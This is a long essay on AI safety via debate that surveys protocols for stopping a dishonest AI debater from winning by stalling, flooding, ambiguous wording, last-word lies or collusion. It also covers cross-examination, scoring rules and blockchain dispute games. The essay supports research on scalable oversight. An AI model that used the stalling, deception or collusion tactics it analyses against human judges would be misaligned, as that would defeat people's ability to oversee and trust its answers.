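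Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and used the most successful, so the dishonest debater didn't lose simply because it committed to a poor lie. The experiment shows that a fixed lie is easier to defeat, but it doesn't test whether committing to an answer prevents delay, because every turn revealed a real pixel and neither debater could waste the other's turn.

In a debate in words, Alice can obey the commitment rule and still stall, because the rule stops her from replacing a refuted claim but doesn't make her defend the one she has. For example, she can stick to Alaska and ask the judge to define a holiday.

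### One refuted point is enough

Competitive debaters lose marks if they leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, which makes it worthwhile to raise as many as possible. Irving and colleagues reverse this incentive by letting a debater win if they expose a flaw in just one argument. If Alice makes ten weak arguments that each take three turns to refute, Bob needs three turns instead of thirty. He can also pick the argument he can refute fastest, so each one she adds gives him another option.

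Judges may find this rule unnatural. Suppose Alice makes one emotionally powerful point and one duller one, and Bob shows that the duller one is misleading. The judge may still believe the powerful one, so Irving and colleagues think judges would need explicit instructions. They also suggest telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate hasn't answered the original question. That would help Bob when he has time to expose one misrepresentation but not to resolve the whole dispute.

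The one-point rule works badly for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice argues that a manuscript is a forgery and points to ten independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely in a forgery as in a genuine manuscript. If the judge starts at even odds, the ten signs together raise the odds of forgery to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. Bob then shows that one sign is equally likely in either kind of manuscript. The odds fall to 38 to 1, or 97 per cent, yet Alice loses under the rule because she lost that point.

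Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. For example, if Alice says that a certain ink is slightly more common in forgeries, Bob could not win by finding that ink in a genuine manuscript.

But Bob could still argue that the ink is 1.2 times as likely in a forgery, not 1.5. If that correction applied to all ten signs, the judge's final confidence would fall from 98 per cent to 86. A dispute over such a small difference could therefore matter a great deal and take many turns, and neither debater has an obvious way to end it. Irving and colleagues say these debates need experiments, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Until those experiments are done, the rule protects against flooding mainly when a conclusion depends on every point being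 true.

### Halving the dispute

A debater can satisfy both these rules by saying very little. Bisection prevents this by requiring her to make a more specific claim on every turn.

Irving and colleagues illustrate such a rule by counting prime numbers. Suppose the debaters are asked how many primes there are up to 1,048,576 (2^20). The correct answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026. She must then say how many of them are in the lower half of the range. The correct number is 43,390. If she gives it, she is claiming 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. If she says 43,391 instead, the error is in the lower half.

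Either way, Bob points to the half with the mistake, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. Each time, the judge checks only that her two numbers add up to the total she gave before. After twenty divisions, the disputed range is a single number. For example, Alice may end up claiming that 1,048,575 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing it by five.

The same method works for a calculation that proceeds in steps. Alice states the result after a million steps and the position after 500,000. Bob says which half contains the error, she gives the position in the middle of that half, and so on. After $k$ exchanges, a dispute over $T$ steps has shrunk to about

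$$\frac{T}{2^k}$$

steps. A million is slightly less than $2^{20}$, so twenty exchanges are enough to reach one step, which the judge checks directly.

Alice can't prolong the debate much by padding the calculation. If she extends it to a billion steps, Bob needs only ten more exchanges. If she refuses to give a midpoint, she has visibly failed to answer, and any midpoint she gives halves the dispute. A dishonest Bob who challenges a correct calculation can't stall either, because he has to pick a half every time and ends up disputing a step that the judge can see is right. By contrast, in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, each additional problem Alice can raise adds to the number of turns Bob needs.

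But the guarantee has conditions. The judge must be able to read each midpoint, which is easy for a count of primes but may be impossible for the state of a large computer program. Every step must also have a definite result, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. If a step involves chance, the debaters may honestly report different midpoints. Bob must also know which half is wrong, and he may not know if the argument is too large for him to search.

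### What the judge has to check

The theory behind these examples assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. This is generous, because an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to work out the right midpoints. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that don't require this assumption for the honest debater. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem alone, and still wins against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

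One model of debate treats human judgement as a black box that answers short questions, and counts how often the judge has to consult it. The motivating example is an AI system that drafts a law or a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage needs checking, but paying experts to read every draft in full would be far too expensive. Debate would let a person judge a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

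One of their theorems concerns a calculation that takes $T$ steps and uses an amount of memory $S$. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are

$$\text{debaters: } T\log T, \qquad \text{judge: } S\log T, \qquad \text{human judgements: } 1.$$

For a million steps and a memory of 1,000 bits, the logarithm is about 20, so the debaters' work is on the order of 20 million steps and the judge's is on the order of 20,000. This is consistent with halving, in which the judge reads one 1,000-bit midpoint in each of about twenty exchanges. For a billion steps, the judge's work rises by only half, and the number of questions for people stays the same.

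The exchange can be even shorter if Alice writes out every step in advance, as in the million-operation example in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Bob then needs only one statement to name a wrong step, so Alice has no later turn in which to stall.

Human judgements vary, so a losing debater might hope for a lucky one. The definition in the 2023 paper allows for this by requiring the honest side to win more than half the time, so the developers can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If the honest debater wins two-thirds of single debates, it will win a majority of 25 independent debates about 96 per cent of the time.

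Brown-Cohen and colleagues note an important limitation, which is that the AI systems must be able to write out their reasoning so that people could, with enough effort, check all of it. A contract drafted from explicit instructions might meet this condition, but an explanation of why the water level stays the same when an iceberg melts is harder to divide into steps. The people in OpenAI's debates were making arguments of this harder kind.

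### Concede or challenge

Barnes and colleagues tried to apply the same idea to arguments in ordinary language. After their free-form debates failed, they wrote rules that make each round narrow the dispute.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims in at most 250 characters.
2. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
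3. For each objection, the debater who receives it either concedes, in which case it becomes part of that debater's argument, or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.
5. When the debaters reach a fixed number of levels (the depth limit), or nobody has challenged an objection, the judge decides the last round.

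These rules would not allow the reply in the iceberg exchange as a response to an objection. The dishonest debater would have to either accept that uneven density was a problem for the argument or stake the debate on the claim that it wasn't. Because both sides write simultaneously, neither can use up the other's turn with a question. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge may also assume it is true, which saves the turns they would have spent proving it.

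The rules also limit the debate's length. With a depth limit of five, there are at most six rounds, and the arguments and objections total about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words. A judge can read that in the ten minutes the team allowed.

A debater can still stall if the dispute is too large for the depth limit. An argument has at most four claims, so each level can cut a dispute to a quarter at best. A million-step dispute would need ten levels. With a limit of five levels, about a thousand steps would remain, and the judge would have to decide between the debaters without seeing the faulty step.

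Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for who picks the objection for the next round, so they let the malicious debater pick. This is a sensible test of the method, because if honesty wins even then, it should also win when someone else picks. But it also lets the malicious debater stall by picking the objection that takes longest to settle. Suppose the depth limit is five and the debaters have challenged three objections, which would take two, four and seven more rounds to settle. Bob, the honest debater, would pick the one that takes two, but Alice picks the one that takes seven, and the debate reaches its limit with that dispute unresolved.

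Bob can keep some long disputes off the list by not raising objections he can't finish explaining and by conceding any of Alice's that don't hurt his case. But suppose Alice raises a false objection that takes seven rounds to refute. Conceding it would ruin Bob's argument, and if he challenges it, she can pick it. The depth limit therefore has to cover the longest dispute Alice can start, even if a much shorter one would expose her. Halving avoids this problem because Bob picks the half, and both halves take equally long.

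### Ambiguous wording

The recursive rules assume that everyone knows what a claim means, but 250 characters about an unfamiliar subject often leave the meaning unclear. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited this by waiting until a claim was attacked to decide what they had meant.

One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't necessarily spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. Alice, defending this argument, says she meant only the ice when Bob attacks the claim about displacement, and says she meant both when he attacks the conclusion.

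Commitment doesn't help much here, because Alice never changes her words. Bob has to use a turn to find out what they mean, or explain to the judge that she has used them in two ways. The team found that this explanation didn't work reliably, even for a fairly simple idea such as displacement. If Alice's argument contains five terms with two readings each, it has 32 possible meanings. Bob might need to ask five questions before he can safely attack it, while Alice needs no extra turn to create the ambiguity.

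The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

Vague wording can also defeat halving. Suppose the state of a calculation is too long to fit into the debate, so Alice describes the midpoint with a short summary that matches a huge number of exact states. Some follow correctly from the start, and others lead correctly to her false result, but none does both. Bob knows she is wrong, but he can't say which half contains the error until she says which state she means.

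### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues responded with a form of cross-examination that only AI systems, or people pretending to be them, can use. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was right after an earlier statement. The copy has no information about what happened later, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack that followed. Each question and answer can be at most 200 characters, and the debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge the most useful answer.

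In the worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. This leads to the claims that there are five primes up to 10 and then that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but the lower part of the range also includes 5, so the debater has counted it twice. If "between" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the only prime left is 7.

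The honest debater asks the earlier copy which it meant, and the copy says 5 is excluded, so the honest debater can attack the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. If different copies gave different answers, the judge could see the contradiction.

Cross-examination removes most of the advantage a staller gains from vague wording. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so Bob can clear up five ambiguous terms without losing a turn. In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle problems in NEXP, a larger class than PSPACE that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, though they give no win rates.

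A dishonest debater can still try to avoid committing to anything. If asked whether a claim is true, Alice's copy might reply that the question is badly framed. Bob can show that reply to the judge if Alice later relies on the claim, so she has to be specific about any claim she wants to use. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

The version for human debaters reintroduced stalling. People can't produce earlier copies of themselves, so if an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters returned to the earlier round, fixed the answer and continued from there. A debater who expected to lose could keep the debate from ever advancing by repeatedly going back. The researchers relied on good faith to prevent this. They also proposed teams of two, in which one partner waits outside and later answers without having heard the rest of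 the debate, but they hadn't tested this.

### When every reply must attack the last argument

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law studied disputes of this kind well before AI debate existed. Many use an argumentation framework, which Dunne (2009) describes in *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks* as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A claim is defensible if it belongs to a group of arguments that don't attack one another and together answer every attack from outside the group.

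In *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001) asked how long a dispute can last if each side must attack the other's most recent argument. This rule prevents either side from changing the subject. When the challenger has no attack left on the latest argument, she may go back, but only to the most recent point where she has a new attack. She also can't reuse an attack that the defender has already answered, because it could only prolong the dispute.

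The defender may withdraw everything except the original claim and start again. One of the paper's examples, adapted here to the holiday debate, shows why. Bob defends Bali. Alice says that the ordinary passport service is too slow, and Bob replies that they can travel a month later. Alice then says that the usual flight is full. Bob's only answer is that another airline has seats on the original date, which contradicts his plan to travel a month later. He withdraws, and when Alice raises the passport again, he mentions the expedited service. He can now use the other airline as well. The dispute takes eight moves, counting the withdrawal, when four would have been enough.

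Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that every dispute over the same claim ends the same way if the players finish it. A losing player therefore gains nothing from delay unless something outside these rules, such as a round limit, ends the dispute early.

If the claim is defensible, the shortest dispute takes two moves for each supporting argument the defender needs. Bob needed two arguments, the expedited service and the other airline, so his shortest dispute takes four moves. If the claim is indefensible, the length of even the shortest dispute can grow exponentially with the number of arguments.

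To prove this, Dunne and Bench-Capon translate disputes into logical proofs. They turn a formula that can never be true into a framework in which the defender in effect claims that it can be. Any complete refutation of that claim can be rewritten, at little extra length, as a proof in a logical system that lacks the cut rule, which allows a proof to establish an intermediate result and then use it to derive something else. Logicians already knew of formulas that have short proofs with the rule but only exponentially long ones without it. A dispute over one of these formulas must therefore be exponentially long too.

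For debate, this means that a rule can make every reply relevant and prohibit repetition, yet still let a debater defend a false claim past any practical limit. This is possible because the defender may start again. Without that right, each of his moves would add a new argument to those he must defend, so the dispute would end after at most about two moves for each argument in the framework. A perfect defender of a true claim never needs to withdraw, so a strict commitment rule does not disadvantage the honest side under optimal play. But real debaters make mistakes, and under that rule Bob would have lost while defending a true claim about Bali because he suggested travelling a month later.

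### Relevance to the main claim

Prakken (2005) explains in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* that a rule of immediate reply can also be too strict for an honest challenger, because the opponent's later statements may reveal a flaw in an earlier one. Suppose Bob says that Bali fits the budget because the trip costs £900 and they have £1,000. Alice raises the passport problem, and Bob answers with an expedited service that costs £200. His two statements together show that the trip is too expensive, but Alice couldn't have known this when he made the first. If each statement allows only one reply, she can't go back and challenge the first, because she has already replied to it with the passport problem.

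Prakken instead lets debaters go back to any earlier statement, provided that the new move is relevant to the main claim. An attack is relevant only if it changes whether the main claim is in good standing. A statement is in good standing at a given point in the dispute if every attack on it has itself been successfully attacked, or if the opponent has conceded it.

In his example, Paul says that his car is safe. Olga asks why, which leaves his claim undefended. Paul says that it has an airbag, which restores the claim. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause, and Paul says that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then points out that the car has a very high top speed. Each of these attacks changes whether Paul's claim is successfully defended. If Olga had asked about a line of argument that Paul had already given up, her question would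 have changed nothing, and the rule would have forbidden it.

A debater's turn ends as soon as the position is back in their favour, so nobody can pile up attacks. Prakken also considers a weaker rule that lets Olga raise the airbag and the top speed together. This rule suits settings such as parliaments, where speakers can't interrupt, but Paul then has to answer both points to save his claim, so flooding becomes possible again.

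Even under the strict rule, Prakken notes, a "filibustering" player can always stall by challenging the premises of each new argument. Every "why?" is relevant because the argument has no support until the other side answers. He warns that this matters more for software than for people, since software programmed to pursue its own interest will search for every way to avoid losing.

A debater can also keep up a flat denial indefinitely. *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures* (2018) describes a stonewalling dialogue in which a speaker answers every objection by saying that, since the original claim is true, the objection must be false or beside the point. The speaker makes essentially the same move each time, but always in reply to a new objection. The paper calls this contest "dialectical fatigue", and a speaker wins it when the other side gives up.

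A relevance rule can also obstruct honest questioning. Prakken describes a witness who says that the suspect was at home with her on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether she is a student and whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and only then points out that students are away in the summer. Prakken's framework does not allow the opening questions because they do not attack anything, even though they lead to an inconsistency in her evidence. Barnes and colleagues' rules avoid this problem because the questioning takes place outside the main debate.

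Since a stubborn debater may never concede, Prakken defines a winner at every moment of the dispute. The person who made the main claim is ahead whenever that claim is in good standing, and otherwise the opponent is. A debater who keeps talking without answering the latest attack would therefore lose if the dispute stopped there.

But this definition, combined with the strict relevance rule, gives a very large advantage to whoever speaks last. The turn passes only when the speaker has moved ahead, so whoever completed the latest turn is winning. Olga wins if the dispute stops after her remark about the top speed, but Paul wins if he has time to reply that he never drives fast. A debater who knows when the dispute will end needs only one relevant objection, saved for the last turn, to win.

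## Stopping rules and payoffs

Saving an objection for the last turn works only if the debater knows which turn is the last. Developers can keep the debater from knowing by letting someone end the debate early or by ending it at random. They can also change the rewards so that a debater with nothing true left to say does better by giving up.

### When the judge ends the debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues ran an experiment with skilled human debaters in which the judge decided when to stop. The judge's score was based on the probability they gave to the correct answer, with 0.05 subtracted each time they chose to continue, so another turn was worth hearing only if they expected it to improve their score by more than that penalty. The AI judge in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) was told to finish in as few rounds as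 it could without losing much accuracy. Each time it continued, it had to explain briefly what information it still needed. The debate also had a maximum number of rounds.

A judge who can end the debate early can cut off a debater who repeats herself, but a debater who is ahead can exploit this power to win before her opponent finishes his argument. Suppose Alice is ahead and Bob has used two of the four turns he needs to explain step 17. If Alice fills her turns with harmless definitions, the judge learns little from each exchange and has less reason to ask for another. The judge may then stop and declare her the winner. If Alice were behind, she would instead try to keep the judge unsure so that the debate continues. If the debaters can read the judge's reasons for continuing, Bob learns what he still has to prove, but Alice also learns which doubt to prolong.

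Irving and colleagues reject using the judge's confidence to decide when to stop a debate because the judge hasn't heard the next objection, as in their example of the passport for Bali. The debaters know what they could say next, so a debater's resignation should be better evidence that the argument is over.

### When a debater resigns

A debater who cares only about winning has no reason to resign. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* partly to address this problem, and he discussed it at length with Rohin Shah in the comments.

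Demski feared that a debater with no honest arguments left would keep making dishonest ones in the hope of getting the last word. Shah replied that a debater can do this and still lose. If the convincing false replies run out before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word, so the true answer is still the best one to open with.

Demski agreed that honesty is then an equilibrium, but thought it a weak one. A debater facing certain defeat scores the same whether it concedes or lies, so it has no incentive to concede rather than lie. If its opponents are imperfect, lying is slightly better. Against an opponent who misses one false reply in fifty, it wins 2 per cent of the time by lying and never by conceding. Training could therefore favour a debater that is honest except when honesty would mean conceding.

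### Ending at random

In Demski's proposal, the debate stops with some probability $p$ after each turn, or earlier if neither side has more to say. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) also uses random endings, but to model people getting tired, losing interest or having to leave.

If $p = 0.1$, a debate lasts ten turns on average. Alice can no longer save the passport objection for a turn she knows is the last. Whenever she raises it, Bob has a 90 per cent chance of getting a turn to mention the expedited service. If she waits one more exchange, the debate has a 19 per cent chance of ending before she can use it.

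Random stopping is much less effective against a debater who wastes time. Suppose the debate has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each turn, Alice has just spoken, and Bob needs four turns to refute her. The debate has seven chances to end before he makes his last point, so he finishes with probability $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent. If Alice makes him waste one turn, there are nine chances and his probability falls to 39 per cent, so she gains from stalling without needing to know when the debate will end.

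With $p = 0.02$, Bob would finish 87 per cent of the time without the wasted turn and 83 per cent with it. But the average debate would last 50 turns, and about one in ten would last more than 114. A fixed limit can be better for an honest debater if everyone knows roughly how long the refutation takes. In this example, seven more turns would always be enough for Bob if Alice couldn't waste any of them.

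### A score for every reply

The second part of Demski's proposal changes the rewards. After each turn, the judge scores the new reply, assuming nobody will refute it. A reply that seems to defeat the previous argument decisively earns 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing reply earns nothing. The scores add up over the debate.

In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks two AI systems what to do with it. The first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the user may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains 1 and the first loses 2. The first then replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes. Both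 finish on −1. The second would have finished on 0 if it had accepted the kitten.

To see why the penalty is 2, call it $L$. Suppose Bob has just refuted Alice, and all she has left is a false reply that will convince the judge until Bob answers it. She gains 1 immediately. If the debate continues, which happens with probability $1-p$, Bob answers and she loses $L$. The expected value of her reply is

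$$1-(1-p)L.$$

Conceding is worth 0. If the penalty $L$ is 1, the false reply is worth $p$, the chance that the debate will end at once, so replying is better than conceding whenever $p$ is above 0. If $L = 2$, the reply is worth $2p-1$, which is worse than conceding when $p$ is below one half. For example, if $p = 0.1$, the reply is worth 0.1 when $L = 1$ and −0.8 when $L = 2$.

The points Alice has already lost make no difference to this calculation. That is the main advantage over a single verdict at the end. Suppose that a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and that the judge will side with whoever spoke last. The false reply again averages −0.8, because Alice wins one time in ten and loses otherwise. But if she concedes she scores −1, so she prefers to lie. If both debaters could always find another convincing reply, she would do better still, winning with probability

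$$p+(1-p)^2p+(1-p)^4p+\dots=\frac{1}{2-p},$$

or 53 per cent of the time.

### Debaters who spare each other

With $L = 1$, whatever one debater gains the other loses. With $L = 2$, each successful reply lowers their combined score by a point, so they would both be better off saying nothing. Kovařík and Carey warn that rewards that aren't zero-sum can lead to an understanding like "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

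Demski quotes Kovařík's example of how this can happen. Bob notices a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. Suppose he would win half the time if he kept quiet. If he mentions the flaw, the judge gets confused one time in ten, and otherwise Bob wins 55 per cent of the time. If a confused judge declares a draw, mentioning the flaw raises Bob's average score from 0 to 0.09. If a confused judge declares that both debaters have lost, mentioning it lowers his average to −0.01, so he keeps quiet.

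Barnes raised the same worry about collusion in the comments. Demski thought this worry treated the training process too much like a person. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, a system trained only on its immediate reward learns to betray. He accepted that a system might develop longer-term goals and collude to achieve them, but considered that a more general problem.

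But Bob may stay silent even if there is no collusion, because he is afraid of the reply. Let $d$ be the chance that the opponent answers convincingly when there is time to do so. A reply is then worth

$$1-(1-p)\,d\,L,$$

whether it is true or false. With $p = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, it pays only if $d$ is below 56 per cent. The scheme works if false replies are above that line and true ones below it. If Alice has a 60 per cent chance of finding a convincing false answer to Bob's true refutation, the refutation is worth −0.08 and he does better to let her lie stand.

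Changing the penalty only moves the threshold. With $L = 5$, Bob wouldn't risk a true refutation if Alice had more than a 22 per cent chance of answering it convincingly. With $L = 1.2$, he would speak up much more readily, but Alice would gain from a lie that he could answer nine times in ten. Demski conceded that the chance of a dishonest answer to a true refutation must always be below one half, which he called "a pretty high bar".

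Irving and colleagues mention a different way to free debaters from earlier mistakes. A new pair of agents argues at each step, and at the end the judge decides which agent in each pair won. The Alice at step seven has no reason to defend a lie told by the Alice at step two. This keeps the rewards zero-sum, and it deters lying if the judge scores an honest concession as a tie. If the judge gives the point to Bob whenever Alice concedes, she would rather lie and hope the debate ends before anyone finds out. The judge also has to assess statements from the middle of the debate, which Irving and colleagues think may be much harder than judging the debate as a whole.

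### A debater who can argue for ever

Shah's case for ordinary zero-sum scoring relied on an honest debater who keeps dividing the answer into smaller claims and an opponent who must dispute one of them each time.

Demski objected that the opponent might refuse to take part. In his example, adapted here to Alice and Bob, Bob says that 2 + 2 = 4 and gives three simple steps. Alice says that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Bob asks which of his steps is wrong. Alice says she doesn't know, but there may be a mistake deep in his argument, and she asks which of her steps is wrong. When Bob says that 2 + 3 isn't 6, she defends her claim by saying that 2 + 4 = 7. She can go on like this indefinitely without contradicting herself.

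A judge can add 2 and 3, but the example stands for questions where no step is that easy to check. Bob could ask Alice how long her argument is, which might expose her if the debate had no limit. If the debate is finite but nobody knows how long it will last, she can name a very large number and expect the debate to end first, so random stopping helps her. Shah preferred rules that make each debater dispute the other's argument. If debaters could still choose which argument to explore, he suggested exploring both, which would take twice the work. Demski suggested that the judge treat repeated dodging as a sign of lying.

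Neither remedy helps if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply. In that case, Shah argued, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. He expected that either the first debater would say anything at all and the second would concede, or both would keep replying and the last speaker would win. A penalty of 2 tends to make the second debater concede, while a penalty of 1 tends to produce endless replies.

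Demski's weaker assumption, that convincing lies are just harder to find during training, doesn't justify his scoring rule. If it holds, a debater who tries to lie forever would usually fail under ordinary scoring too. Demski concluded that the rule would help only in rather strange circumstances.

### Making length expensive

A simpler idea, called discounting, is to shrink the payoffs with every turn. If they shrink by 5 per cent per turn, then after $T$ turns the winner receives $0.95^T$ and the loser $-0.95^T$. Bob now wants to win quickly, but Alice, who is losing, has a new reason to delay. She receives $-0.81$ if she loses after four turns and $-0.36$ if she loses after twenty, so she gains about 0.45 by stalling even if she has no chance of winning.

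Rewards that grow with length have the opposite effect. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the stakes grow by a constant factor each round, but the number of rounds is fixed, so neither debater can change the stakes by delaying. If they could, a losing debater would have a reason to resign early, but a debater who was sure to win would have a reason to prolong the debate. In any zero-sum game, a rule that gives one side a reason to shorten the debate gives the other a reason to extend it.

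Both debaters can want a short debate only if the rewards aren't zero-sum. Suppose a win still scores 1 and a loss −1, but each debater loses 0.05 points for every turn that either of them takes. A stall with a 3 per cent chance of success raises Alice's average score by 0.06 before this deduction, so it isn't worth two turns. If the chance is 24 per cent, the stall raises her average by 0.48 and is worth up to nine turns. To deter her from using four turns on it, the developers would have to deduct more than 0.12 points a turn.

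The same charge falls on Bob. Turning a loss into a win is worth 2 points to him, so at 0.12 a turn he would abandon any refutation that took more than 16 turns, even if he was certain of it. Alice could win by making the refutation look that long. (If the developers tried to restore the zero-sum property by subtracting the debaters' average score from each, the charge would cancel out completely.)

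Penalizing only the debater responsible for the delay avoids these problems. Alice could transfer part of her payoff to Bob for each turn she wasted, which would keep the game zero-sum without penalizing him, but someone has to determine which turns were wasted. Penalizing debaters for the length of their own arguments is easy, but it often punishes the wrong one, since a refutation tends to be longer than the mistake it corrects. A reader of Demski's essay imagined a dispute in which each explanation takes twice as long as the one before. If Alice speaks for 10 minutes, Bob for 20, Alice for 40 and Bob for 80, Bob is penalized for 100 minutes and Alice for 50.

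The developers could also penalize the loser for every turn of the debate. With a penalty of 0.05 a turn, a ten-turn stall with a 24 per cent chance of success would average −0.90, which is still better than the −1 Alice would get for conceding. With a penalty of 0.07 a turn, it would average −1.05, and she should concede. But if her stall succeeded, Bob would be penalized for the delay she had caused.

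### Stopping when the result can't change

In some debates nobody needs to resign, because the trailing debater can no longer catch up. Kovařík and Carey turn their calculation for independent evidence, presented strongest first, into a stopping rule. If the debate has $N$ rounds and the trailing debater's argument in round $n$ had strength $s$, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), that debater's later arguments can together move the belief by at most

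$$(N-n)\,s.$$

The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, so the debate can stop once the judge's belief can no longer move past the midpoint between the two answers.

Suppose Bob puts the probability that a manuscript is a forgery at 80 per cent and Alice puts it at 20 per cent, so the midpoint is 50 per cent. After six of ten rounds, the judge puts it at 95 per cent, which is odds of 19 to 1, or 2.94 in natural log-odds. Alice's sixth argument had a strength of 0.6, and none of her last four can be stronger, so together they can lower the log-odds by at most 2.4. That would leave the judge at 63 per cent, still above the midpoint, so Bob has already won. If Bob had answered 100 per cent and Alice 60, the midpoint would be 80 per cent, or 1.39 in log-odds. Alice could still bring the judge down to that level, so the debate would have to continue.

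Stopping here takes away the extra turns in which a losing debater might hope for a mistake. It also discourages debaters from saving a strong argument for later, since they may never get to use it.

But the rule would fail for arguments that depend on each other. Bob's first three turns on step 17 may not change the judge's mind, because the mistake becomes clear only in the fourth. The formula would then give his remaining arguments a strength of zero and end the debate in Alice's favour before he could expose her mistake.

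Kovařík and Carey also use this method to estimate how far a finished debate may be from the truth. Suppose the question depends on 30 facts, the debaters revealed 20 of them in ten rounds, and neither side's last argument was stronger than 0.1. The ten missing facts could shift the judge's log-odds by at most 1. If the judge finished at 95 per cent, the correct belief lies between 87 and 98 per cent. A wider range would suggest that the limit was too short.

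A judge can sometimes learn how much evidence each side has without hearing it all. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) gives the example of a politician who hears economists argue about raising the minimum wage. The politician could announce that she will be more impressed by examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters is irrelevant, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that fits. If one example in ten fits, an economist with 30 examples has a 96 per cent chance of producing one, and an economist with five has a 41 per cent chance. By hearing one example from each side, she would learn something about the evidence she never hears, and the economists would have little time to waste. The method works only if the number of examples is a good guide to the answer.

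### Penalties for stalling

The developers could also penalise stalling directly, if someone can recognise it. Software can forbid a debater to repeat a sentence, but Kovařík and Carey note that only a judge can enforce a ban on repeating the same point in different words. Stalling is even harder to recognise when it takes the form of a request for clarification. Suppose one request in ten is a stall, and the judge recognises 80 per cent of the stalls but also penalises 20 per cent of the honest requests. Out of 100 requests, the judge would penalise 8 stalls and 18 honest requests. Honest debaters might then learn not to ask for clarification when they need it.

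Kovařík and Carey mention a countermeasure from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which is to give people an exam on the subject and see whether the discussion improves their results. A debater who only wasted time should not improve them. But the first three turns of Bob's explanation might not improve them either, so the exam would have to come after he completes his argument, which a successful stall prevents.

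Bob, the opponent, is better placed to notice a stall because he knows what he was about to say when Alice interrupted him. He also has a reason to accuse her falsely. Kovařík and Carey therefore consider a second debate about whether one of the debaters is arguing fairly, but they warn that this question may be harder to judge than the original one.

In the iceberg exchange from OpenAI's experiments, deciding whether the dishonest debater's question about density was a stall would be harder for the judge than deciding what happens to the water level, which was all the original debate required. The judge would need to know whether the answer mattered, which depends on the physics they already found confusing. They would also need to estimate how quickly the honest debater could have finished without the interruption, and decide whether the dishonest debater had really understood the question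 all along.

If a debate about fairness uses the turns of the main debate, Alice can stall by accusing Bob of stalling. The developers could instead hold it after the main debate, since they don't have to assign the training reward until both debates are over. That would protect Bob's remaining turns, but the second debate would also need a limit, and Alice could try to run out the time there.

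## Clocks and deposits in disputes over computations

A chess clock limits each player's total thinking time, so nobody has to judge why a player is slow. Engineers have built similar clocks into dispute games that check computations for blockchains. These games resemble AI debate because two sides defend different answers before a referee that is too weak to work out the answer alone. Delay has been a practical problem in these games because it can hold up large sums of money.

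### A referee that checks one step

A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public record that many computers maintain. It can run programs, but this is expensive because every computer repeats the work. Networks such as Arbitrum therefore do most of their computing elsewhere. Someone processes a batch of transactions, posts the result on Ethereum and puts down a deposit. On Arbitrum's main network this happens about once an hour, and anyone then has about seven days to dispute the result. If nobody does, users can withdraw money that depends on it.

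Suppose Alice posts a false result and Bob posts the correct one, and a program on Ethereum referees the dispute. Alice and Bob keep halving the disputed computation until a single step remains, and the program checks that step. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that the honest side needs at most about 60 moves.

The idea comes from refereed delegation, in which a weak computer gives a long calculation to several stronger ones. If their results differ, it queries them until it finds the right answer, which works as long as at least one of them is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the model to Feige and colleagues, and credits later protocols by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum with making it much more efficient than relying on a single untrusted computer. Today's dispute games still use their basic method.

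### Losing slowly

Bob wins such a dispute if he can make all his moves. But every pending withdrawal has to wait until the dispute ends, so someone who wants to damage the network or extort money from it may mount a delay attack, dragging out a dispute they are willing to lose.

With no deadline, Alice could stop making moves. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the original Arbitrum design, launched in 2020, prevented this. Each side had a clock that ran only during its own turn, and a side lost if its clock reached zero.

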